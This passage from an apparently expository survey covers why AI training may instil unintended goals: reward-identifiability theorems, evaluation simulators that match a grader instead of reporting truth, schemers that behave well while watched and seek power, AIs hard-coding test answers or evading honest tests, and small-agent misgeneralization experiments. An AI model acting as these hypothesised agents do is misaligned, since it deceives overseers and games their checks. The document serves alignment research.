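where θ₂ is the second principal angle between the training environments, and η and σ are positive constants that depend on the problem. The reversed reward does not violate this bound, because a small β makes θ₂ small and the bound correspondingly loose.

Their second theorem covers one expert and a nearby environment. The regret there is at most

(2/η) · max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max),

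where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. Small changes in the dynamics keep θ_max small. A developer therefore wants a wide second angle between training environments and a narrow largest angle between training and deployment.

The constants make both guarantees weak in practice. With the usual entropy bonus, the first bound contains the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH/τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest possible reward and τ is the size of the bonus. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, the product of these two factors is about 2 trillion, so ε̂ would have to be extremely small. A Tsallis entropy bonus avoids the exponential growth with H. The bounds also loosen as the expert becomes more deterministic, consistent with the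 earlier finding that an expert who never errs reveals less. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst-case conditions and leave open how much they could be tightened.

Their experiment suggests that the angle is a useful guide even where the bound is not. Two experts crossed a grid, each with wind from a different direction, and the learner received between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger wind widened the second angle. As the angle widened, the learned reward came closer to the true one and transferred better to both a grid with wind from a third direction and a windless grid with relabelled actions.

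### Why two theorems on small changes disagree

Skalse and Abate found no guarantee even for nearly identical dynamics. Both their result and the second theorem are correct. They reach different conclusions because they allow different rewards and measure error differently.

Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards on states and actions, which rules out successor redistribution but not misleading shaping. Even a tiny change in the dynamics can then make the shaped reward misleading. Suppose that in the two-action example action 1 now leads to R 1% of the time instead of never. A potential of X at state L gives action 1 a bonus of 0.9X, which is normally cancelled by a deduction at L. The agent now avoids that deduction 1% of the time, for an average gain of 0.009X. Action 2 is worth 1, so the reward misleads the agent into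 choosing action 1 once X exceeds about 111.

A limit on the size of rewards, which appears in the second theorem as D, rules this out. If the agent can earn or lose at most 10 points per step, X is at most 10 and action 1 gains at most 0.09, so the agent still chooses action 2.

The choice of error measure matters when little is at stake. If action 2 were truly worth only 0.05, a gain of 0.09 would be enough to reverse the agent's choice. Skalse and Abate rescale rewards before comparing how they rank policies, so a reversal counts in full however few points are lost. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count the points lost, here 0.05. Skalse and Abate prove that two demonstrators can behave almost identically while their rewards are the maximum distance apart under their measure, even if all rewards are required to have the same overall size. Such rewards can consist almost entirely of the same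 shaping and differ only in a tiny remainder with opposite signs.

The two papers do not disagree about perfect transfer either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had already proved in 2023 that learning from a single expert cannot guarantee perfect transfer to all dynamics close to the training ones, unless the learner narrows the range of possible rewards. The more hopeful theorem is the relevant one for a developer who can cap rewards and accept a small loss, for example when a robot's wheels wear down. It is much less useful when an agent gains a new tool, because that typically makes a previously impossible transition certain.

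### Choosing the next environment

If variety matters most, a developer who can collect only a few demonstrations should collect them where they add the most. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for doing this when environments are easy to change but expert time is scarce. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change an object's friction or weight, but a skilled operator has to perform every demonstration. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list and watches the expert act there.

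The reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, and the learner estimates the weights. For each environment, it calculates how sensitive the best policy is to a small change in the weights. A few demonstrations are enough to detect a change that strongly affects the policy, but no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal a change that has no effect on it, as happens with shaping and with rewards in states the expert cannot reach. Villin and colleagues call this sensitivity, calculated for every direction of change, the information that the environment provides.

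The learner adds up the information from all rounds so far to find how uncertain each direction still is. It then compares the information each environment would add with the information it already has. Suppose it has collected 100 units of information about one direction and 1 unit about another. An environment that adds 5 units about the first direction has a gain of 5/100 = 0.05, while one that adds half a unit about the second has a gain of 0.5/1 = 0.5. The learner chooses the second environment, although it provides less information in total.

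This gain also limits how badly the learned reward can transfer. In each available environment, the regret is at most the gain times a constant shared by all the environments. The next demonstration is therefore most useful in the environment where the current reward could fail worst.

The calculation depends on the true reward, which is unknown at the start. The learner therefore goes through the environments in turn until its estimate is good enough, then starts choosing among them. After this warm-up, the bound on regret across the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects how long the warm-up takes but not how fast the bound falls afterwards.

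For an environment outside the list, the bound on regret has two parts:

regret ≤ (a part that shrinks with more demonstrations) + (a constant) × g⊥B².

B limits the size of the reward weights, and g⊥ measures how much the new environment's best policy depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. The second part is an irreducible bias, meaning that more demonstrations from the same list can't shrink it. It disappears if the listed environments together reveal everything that matters in the new one. At the support desk, demonstrations from many versions of the old ticket system would shrink the first part, but the error from not knowing the value of deleting a ticket would remain in the second until some training environment let an expert delete one.

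### Results on random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had 10 training environments and 100 demonstrations, and was then tested on 1,000 unseen environments. They used two kinds of training set, one in which all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree and one in which some were close to each other and some were isolated. The comparison included an earlier method by Buening and colleagues (2024), which designs environments where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst. The table gives the worst regret over the unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

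| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Adversarial imitation in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
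| Imitation designed to withstand varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With an evenly varied set of environments, most of the benefit came from the variety itself, and going through the environments in turn worked almost as well as actively choosing among them. Active choice helped more with an uneven set, where it cut the worst regret by about a third. In that case, the learner mostly chose the most isolated environment and those whose rewards transferred well to most of the others. IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions there, so using an ambiguous reward in a new environment can be worse than using no reward at all.

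The second test used 100 mazes of 49 cells each, with three goals whose rewards varied from run to run. Choosing mazes actively without a warm-up took 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The version without a warm-up therefore did best in both tests, although the guarantee covers only the version with one. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may naturally begin with environments that reveal something new.

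The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. These mazes are informative because an expert that cannot reach a goal wanders at random through the open cells, which shows that they are all equally rewarding. When the expert can reach a goal, it heads down a corridor, and the learner cannot tell whether the corridor itself is rewarding or only leads to a reward.

### Learning with the new environment in view

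Sometimes a developer has demonstrations from only one environment but already knows where the system will run. The usual procedure estimates a reward and then plans with it in the new environment, so any error in the estimated reward carries directly into the new environment's values. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve both problems together with what they call a coupled minimax approach, which cancels the leading effect of this error. Errors from estimating the dynamics of either environment remain.

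They tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. The learner had 2,500 demonstration episodes from the original environment and 25,000 episodes without rewards from the new one. At the lowest level of randomness they tried, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7, but reduced regret only from 0.171 to 0.168. It gave a much better estimate of how patients would fare but led to nearly the same treatment decisions.

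Hao and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for giving no treatment in each state, rather than by inferring it from the evidence. This fixes exactly the one number per state that Cao and colleagues identified as free. If the assumption is wrong, the learned reward can still match the demonstrations but be misleading in the new environment. The guarantees also require the demonstrations to cover the states and actions that the best policy in the new environment would use.

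### Pooling people who want different things

Demonstrators often have different rewards but share an environment. When a city closes a train line, commuters who care about speed, cost or crowding will change their routes in different ways. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, predict such changes by pooling data from many agents. They assume that each agent's tendencies to choose one action over another are a mixture of a few shared patterns. An agent then doesn't have to visit every state, as long as others visit the ones it misses. However many agents visit a state, they must differ enough to reveal all the shared patterns there.

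To test this condition, Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the agents who revealed the most about one pattern in certain states. The error in that pattern grew with the number of deletions, and it grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting those agents. They then tested transfer in a simulated recommender system by suppressing each user's preferred genre, which pushed users into states they had rarely visited. For every additional 10% of time that users spent in states outside their own data, two methods that treat users separately lost about 17 percentage points of return, while the pooled method showed no clear decline.

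Pooling data across agents fills gaps in coverage but does not replace a second environment. The agents all face the same dynamics, so reward shaping still cannot be detected. Tran and colleagues also have to assume the value of one number per state. They tested policy transfer only in the recommender system because plausible changes to their other two environments did not take agents far enough outside their data.

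### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees apply to finite environments, and most of the test environments were small enough to solve exactly. Tran and colleagues recovered rewards in a driving task with continuous states, but their guarantees do not cover it. Villin and colleagues list larger environments and features learned by neural networks as future work.

The guarantees also require that the known features can express the true reward. If the support desk's features record only whether a ticket is open, no choice of environments can teach the learner that the company wants the customer's problem solved. The maze and random-environment tests avoided this limitation by giving every state-action pair its own feature.

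The experts must be close to optimal in every environment, and the learner must know how random their choices are. Both Villin and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow some departure from this, but their results then include an additional error that depends on how far the experts fall short. Skalse and Abate prove that in a single environment, a reward learned with a wrong estimate of the randomness still ranks all policies correctly, though no other kind of mistake in the model of the expert is harmless. With two environments, a wrong estimate of the randomness can matter. An expert who is careful in a familiar setting and erratic in a strange one appears to have larger rewards in the first than in the second, and a learner that assumes equal care in both may find no reward that fits them exactly.

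## Theory: what training behaviour says about a trained agent's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning at least produces a reward function that developers can inspect. With a trained agent, they see only its behaviour and have to guess which goal it will pursue in untested conditions.

### An agent that passes training with the wrong goal

Friedl and colleagues treat an agent as a function that takes a set of conditions, such as how often each kind of ticket arrives, and returns a policy. A goal is a utility function U, which assigns each outcome a number. An agent is robustly capable under some conditions if its policy is optimal for U in all of them.

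Goal-environment ambiguity occurs when two goals, U and Ũ, have the same optimal policies under every training condition. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, in some other condition, every optimal policy for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. Lemma 1 concerns training that may produce any agent that is robustly capable under the training conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such training may produce an agent that pursues Ũ in new conditions.

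The proof uses an agent that has accurate beliefs about the world and is optimal for Ũ under all conditions. In training, whatever is optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U, so this agent is robustly capable by the developers' standard, and training may produce it. In the condition where the goals diverge, the agent is still optimal for Ũ, so it scores very badly on U. An agent that acts on reward B at the support desk is an example.

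The definition of ambiguity is strict. If one training ticket in 10,000 came with the deletion tool, A and B would no longer have the same optimal policies, and the lemma would not apply. But an agent acting on B would lose only 2 points on that one ticket, or 0.0002 points per ticket on average. A difference that small might easily go uncorrected in a real training run.

### Honest answers and answers that look right

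Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes about facts its developers cannot observe. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. They prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers might therefore train honesty, but it requires someone to judge which answers are true.

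In one of their examples, an agent labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and is rewarded when its label matches a human engineer's verdict. Suppose the engineer overlooks 60% of the bugs of a certain kind, and the agent can recognize these bugs but cannot predict which ones the engineer will miss. For code with such a bug, "correct" matches the engineer's verdict 60% of the time and "faulty" 40%. The agent therefore gets more reward by calling the code correct, even though it can recognize the bug.

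Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, which predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting what it believes. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. For example, if the evaluator is an engineer who misses only 40% of bugs, and the agent can't predict which ones, the mistakes aren't learnable and the honest answer still gets the most reward.

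When an agent can learn its evaluator's mistakes, the training reward favours the wrong goal, which is a case of misspecification. If the agent instead trains only on code simple enough for the engineer to judge without error, reporting the truth and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward, so training favours neither goal. The two goals lead to different behaviour when the agent receives code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may still produce the evaluation simulator if the evaluator never errs in training but does err in some other condition, and training is indifferent among robustly capable agents.

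This tie is harder to break than the one at the support desk, where the company could add the deletion tool to training and penalize its use. In the code example, the situations that would break the tie are ones the engineer cannot judge. The company could plant subtle faults so that it knows the right answers, but this would only cover faults that someone knows how to plant.

Testing the agent before deployment has a similar limit. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents whose behaviour can depend on signs that they are being tested. Under certain assumptions about how flexible their policies are, passing a finite set of tests shows only that an agent complies when tested, which is also true of some agents that behave differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro adds that such tests can still find failures and show how an agent behaves in the conditions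 they cover.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An agent's behaviour can be unpredictable even to someone who knows its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome, which we can take to be the highest recovery rate. They assume the AI is grounded, meaning it has correct beliefs about what each treatment does in the training environment.

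In their example, there are five equally common types of patient. Types 1 and 4 have one level of blood pressure and the other types have another. Patients of types 3 and 4 recover with treatment 0, and patients of types 1, 2 and 4 recover with treatment 1. The AI therefore prefers treatment 1 in training. It then moves to a clinic where everyone also takes a second drug, which gives all patients the blood pressure of types 1 and 4. Nothing changes for those two types. But nobody has seen how either treatment works for types 2, 3 and 5 at this blood pressure, so the AI could believe either of two world models:

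| Recovery rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both world models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under the first world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the second world model | 80% | 40% |

The first model leads the AI to choose treatment 1, and the second leads it to choose treatment 0. Both models predict identical training results, so an observer can't infer from the AI's behaviour in training which treatment it will choose.

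An observer can rule out a treatment if some other treatment beats it under every world model that fits the data. The worst case for treatment 1 is that it helps none of the patients whose blood pressure changed, while treatment 0 helps all of them. Treatment 1 then has a recovery rate of 40%, which is 40 points lower than treatment 0's 80%. In the worst case for treatment 0, its rate is 20%, which is 80 points lower than treatment 1's 100%. Neither treatment beats the other under every model, so the observer cannot rule out either one.

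The general condition for ruling out treatment d\* in favour of d, when the agent has no other information about the patient, is

P_d(z, recovered) + P_d\*(z, not recovered) > 1,

where z is the new condition and each term is a share of all training patients given that treatment. Suppose most patients already had the new blood pressure in training. If 80% of all patients had it and recovered with treatment 1, and 50% had it and did not recover with treatment 0, the sum is 1.3. Under any world model that fits these data, treatment 1 helps at least 80% of patients at the new clinic and treatment 0 helps at most 50%, so the AI will not choose treatment 0.

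Neither term can exceed the share of patients who had condition z in training. If that share is below one half for both treatments, the observer can't rule out either treatment. If the condition never occurred in training, both terms are zero. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no training data can rule out any decision.

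Some information about the new environment helps. If the observer knows that 90% of patients at a new clinic have the blood pressure of types 1 and 4, up from 40% in training, they can conclude that treatment 1 falls short of treatment 0 by at most about 55 points, rather than 100. This still doesn't rule out treatment 0. Observing the agent in several training environments can also narrow the range, for much the same reason that a second environment helps to identify an expert's reward.

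### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

The AI in the medical example has the intended goal but may have false beliefs about the new clinic, whereas the agent in the proof of Lemma 1 has accurate beliefs and the wrong goal. An observer may be unsure about both an AI's beliefs and its goal. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured outcome for at least 90% of the patients who recover. The worst-case gap then widens from −40 to −64 points for treatment 1, and from −80 to −82 for treatment 0. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured outcome, both gaps are −100, and the observer can infer nothing from training behaviour about what the AI will choose.

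The two problems need different fixes. Data on patients who take the second drug would correct a false belief about the treatments. But if a code checker aims to match the engineer's verdicts, teaching it more about code and engineers would only help it match those verdicts more closely.

It can be hard to tell from training behaviour whether an agent has the wrong goal or a mistaken belief about what its developers want. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay published on the Alignment Forum in December 2025, gives the example of an AI that receives low reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training might make the AI want to hard-code answers, or the AI might still want to do what the developers want but come to believe that they want hard-coded answers. Both changes produce the same behaviour in training. To tell which change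 occurred, the developers could convince the AI that they do not want hard-coded answers and see whether it stops hard-coding them.

### Separating a goal from bad planning

Behaviour also depends on how well an agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). Any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

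When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that this favours some absurd explanations. In one, the person cares about nothing and the planner follows the observed policy. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so hardly any explanation of the same policy can be much shorter.

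Every explanation also has a reversed version, in which the reward is −R and the planner treats each reward as its negative. The two minus signs add almost no code, so comparing the explanations' simplicity cannot show whether a person competently pursues R or pursues −R and gets it wrong every time.

Unlike the ambiguity between A and B, this ambiguity can't be resolved by observing the agent with new tools or in new environments. Suppose the support-desk agent has the reward −A, under which solving a ticket is worth −1 and deleting it is worth 1, and a planner that always picks the worst action. It solves every ticket, and keeps doing so when the deletion tool becomes available. An agent that pursues A competently would behave identically in every environment. The difference matters once someone uses the inferred reward with a different planner. A competent planner given −A would delete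 every ticket. Demonstrations from several environments don't solve this problem, because the guarantees for them assume that the learner knows how the expert plans.

Armstrong and Mindermann write about inferring what people want, but the same question would arise if developers wanted to predict what a trained agent would pursue after an update improved its planning.

They argue, but do not prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, partly because it has to specify the size of every human bias. However long it is, the reasonable explanation might still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, which would make the absurd ones slightly longer. Even then, its reversed twin would be about as short, so simplicity would favour the right answer by a few lines of code at most.

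A second objection is that the same reasoning would discredit simplicity in physics, where a theory can also have contrived rivals that make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that physicists can use such rivals interchangeably, because they only need the predictions. R and −R are not interchangeable, because maximizing R leads to the opposite actions from maximizing −R.

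Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as rational, which observation alone cannot supply. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the possibility that a person wants the opposite of what they seem to pursue. It would not rule out a reward for following the person's own policy, since the person pursues that reward perfectly.

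### What the proofs leave open

None of these results gives a probability. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on perfect feedback holds whether training produces an evaluation simulator in half of all runs or in one run in a billion. The theorem assumes that training is indifferent. By their definition, training is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one, whatever agent it starts from. Given this assumption, Friedl and colleagues only have to prove that a badly generalizing agent exists. A developer with good evidence that the training method favours honest agents can reject the assumption, and the theorem then does not apply.

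The most common reply to such arguments is that every training method has an inductive bias, so real training favours some goals over others. This is surely right, but the bias does not have to favour the intended goal. In the code example, an honest agent only needs to understand code, while an evaluation simulator also needs a model of the engineer's blind spots, which seems to make honesty simpler. But a language model trained on large amounts of human writing may already have a good model of human mistakes, in which case honesty's advantage could be small.

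Whether these biases are predictable enough to rely on is an empirical question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, tests how far an agent's training history predicts its goal in new environments.

Pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text, could also determine which goal the model learns when several would earn equal reward in training. The behavioral selection essay suggests that the model may start out closer to the intended goal because it has learned to imitate people and developers have described the goal to it in writing. It also notes that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying certain tricks that would have earned them more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. The essay predicts that this influence will weaken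 as developers use more reinforcement learning.

Developers could also look inside the model. The theorems on eliciting latent knowledge concern training that depends only on behaviour. Santos-Grueiro argues that ruling out the remaining possibilities requires information beyond a model's inputs and outputs. Two agents that behave identically in training may compute their actions differently, and an agent may have less control over its internal computations than over its answers.

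Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively in this way. They ask how a measurement could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. Any goal has endless more specific versions, so the result depends on which candidate goals the researcher included. In their view, attributing a goal to a system only indicates how well a particular formal model fits that system.

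This is a serious problem for anyone trying to identify an unknown goal. It matters less when developers already have two candidate goals, A and B, and only need to know which better predicts what the agent will do with a new tool. Even then, they need examples to calibrate the measurement. Recordings of agents in the old ticket system would not be enough unless the developers already knew which agents were acting on A and which on B. They might get suitable examples by training some agents in settings where A and B favour different actions, but they would then have to assume that the measurement also works on agents trained in other settings.

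### Which motivations training selects

The behavioral selection model is a way to work out which goals training favours. It is based on cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some outcome. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions. In the essay's terms, a motivation is fit if acting on it in training helps preserve its influence on the AI's behaviour through deployment.

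To estimate fitness, the essay draws a graph of causes and effects that runs from the AI's actions through reward to this later influence. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. A motivation to pass only the valid tests is not maximally fit, because the agent could earn more by also passing erroneous tests and pleasing the reward model. The essay identifies three families of motivations that are maximally fit in this simplified picture:

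| Family | What the AI aims for | Likely behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence over its own future behaviour | Probably keeps doing what training would reward |
| Schemers | A long-term goal that it can pursue once deployed | Tries to gain lasting power, which helps with almost any long-term goal |
| Kludges | A mixture of narrower aims that together earn high reward | Depends on the mixture, and may stay close to training behaviour |

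*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the same author, stresses that all three lead to the same behaviour in training if only one behaviour earns the most reward. At the support desk, each would solve every ticket. After the deletion tool arrives, a reward-seeker deletes tickets if it expects this to score well. A kludge whose aims include a short list may delete them too. A schemer does whatever keeps it in use, which probably means leaving the tool alone while the company is watching.

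Fitness alone therefore cannot predict which of these motivations an AI will have. The essay compares the problem to Bayesian inference, in which prior odds combine with evidence. Suppose the intended motivation starts out nine times as likely as reward-seeking. If both earn the same reward in training, the odds stay at 9 to 1. If flaws in the reward make training 27 times as likely to preserve reward-seeking as the intended motivation, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of reward-seeking. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the essay gives none.

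Several considerations might set the prior odds on a trained agent's goal, and they point in different directions. General goals such as reward may be simpler to represent than a long list of special aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking, like other kinds of fitness-seeking, saves time because it needs no reasoning about how reward serves some further goal. Kludges may be faster still, because they rely on habits suited to each situation.

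One argument for expecting schemers is that many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. A reader objected in the comments that counting goals this way is invalid without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The objection seems right. If a thousand goals would lead to scheming, but training is a million times less likely to produce each of them than a single rival goal, then all thousand together are still a thousand times less likely than the rival.

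Developers also select among models by testing them before release. In an honest test, they credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, which reveals its motivation. But an AI that wants to keep its influence, and possibly a schemer, may refuse because it expects the developers to change it if it accepts. Repeated testing could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave AIs whose motivations are best at passing tests. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises the related worry that training may improve a model's test results without changing its motivations.

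The essay mostly brings together existing ideas and reports no experiments, so its three families are hypotheses about what training might produce. Its author also acknowledges that the model works poorly if the order of events in training matters a lot. For example, an AI penalized for an early attempt at cheating may never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward. A larger omission, according to the follow-up, is that AI systems may change their motivations by reflecting on them or by exchanging ideas with other AI systems after deployment. If that is the main influence, even a complete account of training would not predict their eventual goals.

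## Experiments on small agents that learn the wrong goal

Experiments are needed to show that training does produce agents with the wrong goal, because theorems can establish only that it may. Since 2022, researchers have run these experiments on small agents in video games and mazes. The researchers write the reward function, so they know the intended goal, and they choose exactly what changes between training and testing.

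### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained neural networks to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. Each agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, so memorizing a few routes would not have been enough.

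In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so going for the coin and going right were the same thing. In the tests, the coin was placed randomly within reach. The agents still dealt with the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run.

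Training on the 100,000 levels had made the agents skilful without correcting their goal, because the coin was in the same place in every level. The researchers then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels, varying the share from 0 to 20%. Randomising just 2% of the levels made the agents go for the coin much more often, and larger shares helped further. Even at 0%, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

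In a maze game, a mouse earned a reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. Training with the cheese at random places in a region near the corner helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large, possibly because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

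The third game had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while collecting keys earned nothing. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Like the agent in Marklund and colleagues' theory, the agents treated a means as an end, but here the reward function was correct and the mistake was in the policy.

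An agent of this type has an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. To see more precisely what each part had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end passable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. A developer who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop.

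Telling a wrong goal from incompetence requires a further test. Langosco and colleagues compared how likely a run would be under two explanations: an agent pursuing some goal, or a simple rule that reacts to the neighbouring cell. On a 20-by-20 grid, runs in which the agent headed for the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for runs in which it wandered at random until it happened on a memorized path. The researchers had constructed these runs to be clear examples, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

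### Colour, shape and chance

In a second maze game, location gave no clue and the agent had to choose between color and shape. It was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, leaving out those where the red line was in the way. This was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training fit both goals.

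The 89% is weak evidence that agents in general pay more attention to colour than to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game and tested them on over 10 million episodes. They found that the agents had learned to detect the target through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

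*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* used a larger variety of objects and found the opposite tendency. The study trained 108 agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. Each agent then had to choose between two objects in 276 test environments, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. Although training did not constrain these choices, they were mostly consistent. The study gave each object a score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

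Shape usually influenced the agent's preferences more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences. A model with only a few variables predicted these preferences from the training history, even for kinds of training not used to fit it. The inductive bias that favours one goal over another is therefore partly predictable, at least in small mazes. But it may not favour the goal the designer wanted, and a designer would have to measure it for each new kind of agent.

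### Conditions that the agent changes itself

In the experiments described so far, the researchers changed the environment. These include two cases from Shah and colleagues, in which one agent kept collecting shields when its episodes became longer and another followed a bot that visited spheres in the wrong order. In a third case, the agent changed the environment itself. It was rewarded for chopping trees in a small grid world that never reset, and it learned continuously, with no separate test phase. The best policy would have left enough trees standing for the forest to regrow, but the agent learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped out the trees.

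While the agent was still clumsy, it could not chop fast enough to threaten the forest, so chopping quickly did not conflict with chopping sustainably. The agent's growing skill brought the two into conflict. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by members of the same team, uses this case to argue that continual learning does not remove the problem, because every action is in effect a test of what the agent has learned so far. The trees eventually grew back and the agent recovered, but if the environment had been slightly different, the loss would have been permanent and further learning could not have corrected it.

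The post also describes, from memory, how the team arrived at its examples. In the shield game, the agents at first learned to run away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. The tree game began as a never-ending version of the shield game, but the team could not find an algorithm that worked on it and eventually took the shields out. The agent that followed the wrong bot needed no such adjustments. Many other ideas never produced results good enough to publish.

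The researchers looked for environments where the failure would be clear, which does not weaken their evidence about causes. Because they controlled the coin's position and knew the right goal, the coin experiment could show that a fixed position leads to the wrong goal and that varying the position largely prevents it. However, the share of failures in these experiments cannot be used to estimate how often large systems learn wrong goals. Large systems also train on much more varied data, which will break many accidental correlations but may leave others that nobody has thought to look for.

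### Why ordinary training tolerates a rare mistake

Real training data would seldom have the coin in the same place every time. More often, a few unusual cases would contradict the proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many such cases it takes to keep an agent from learning that goal.

They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never counts against an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible result under the true goal. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. A proxy-distinguishing distribution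 shift is a change from training to deployment in which β is larger than α. The main worry is an α close to 0 with a β close to 1. (What Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity corresponds roughly to an α of exactly 0.)

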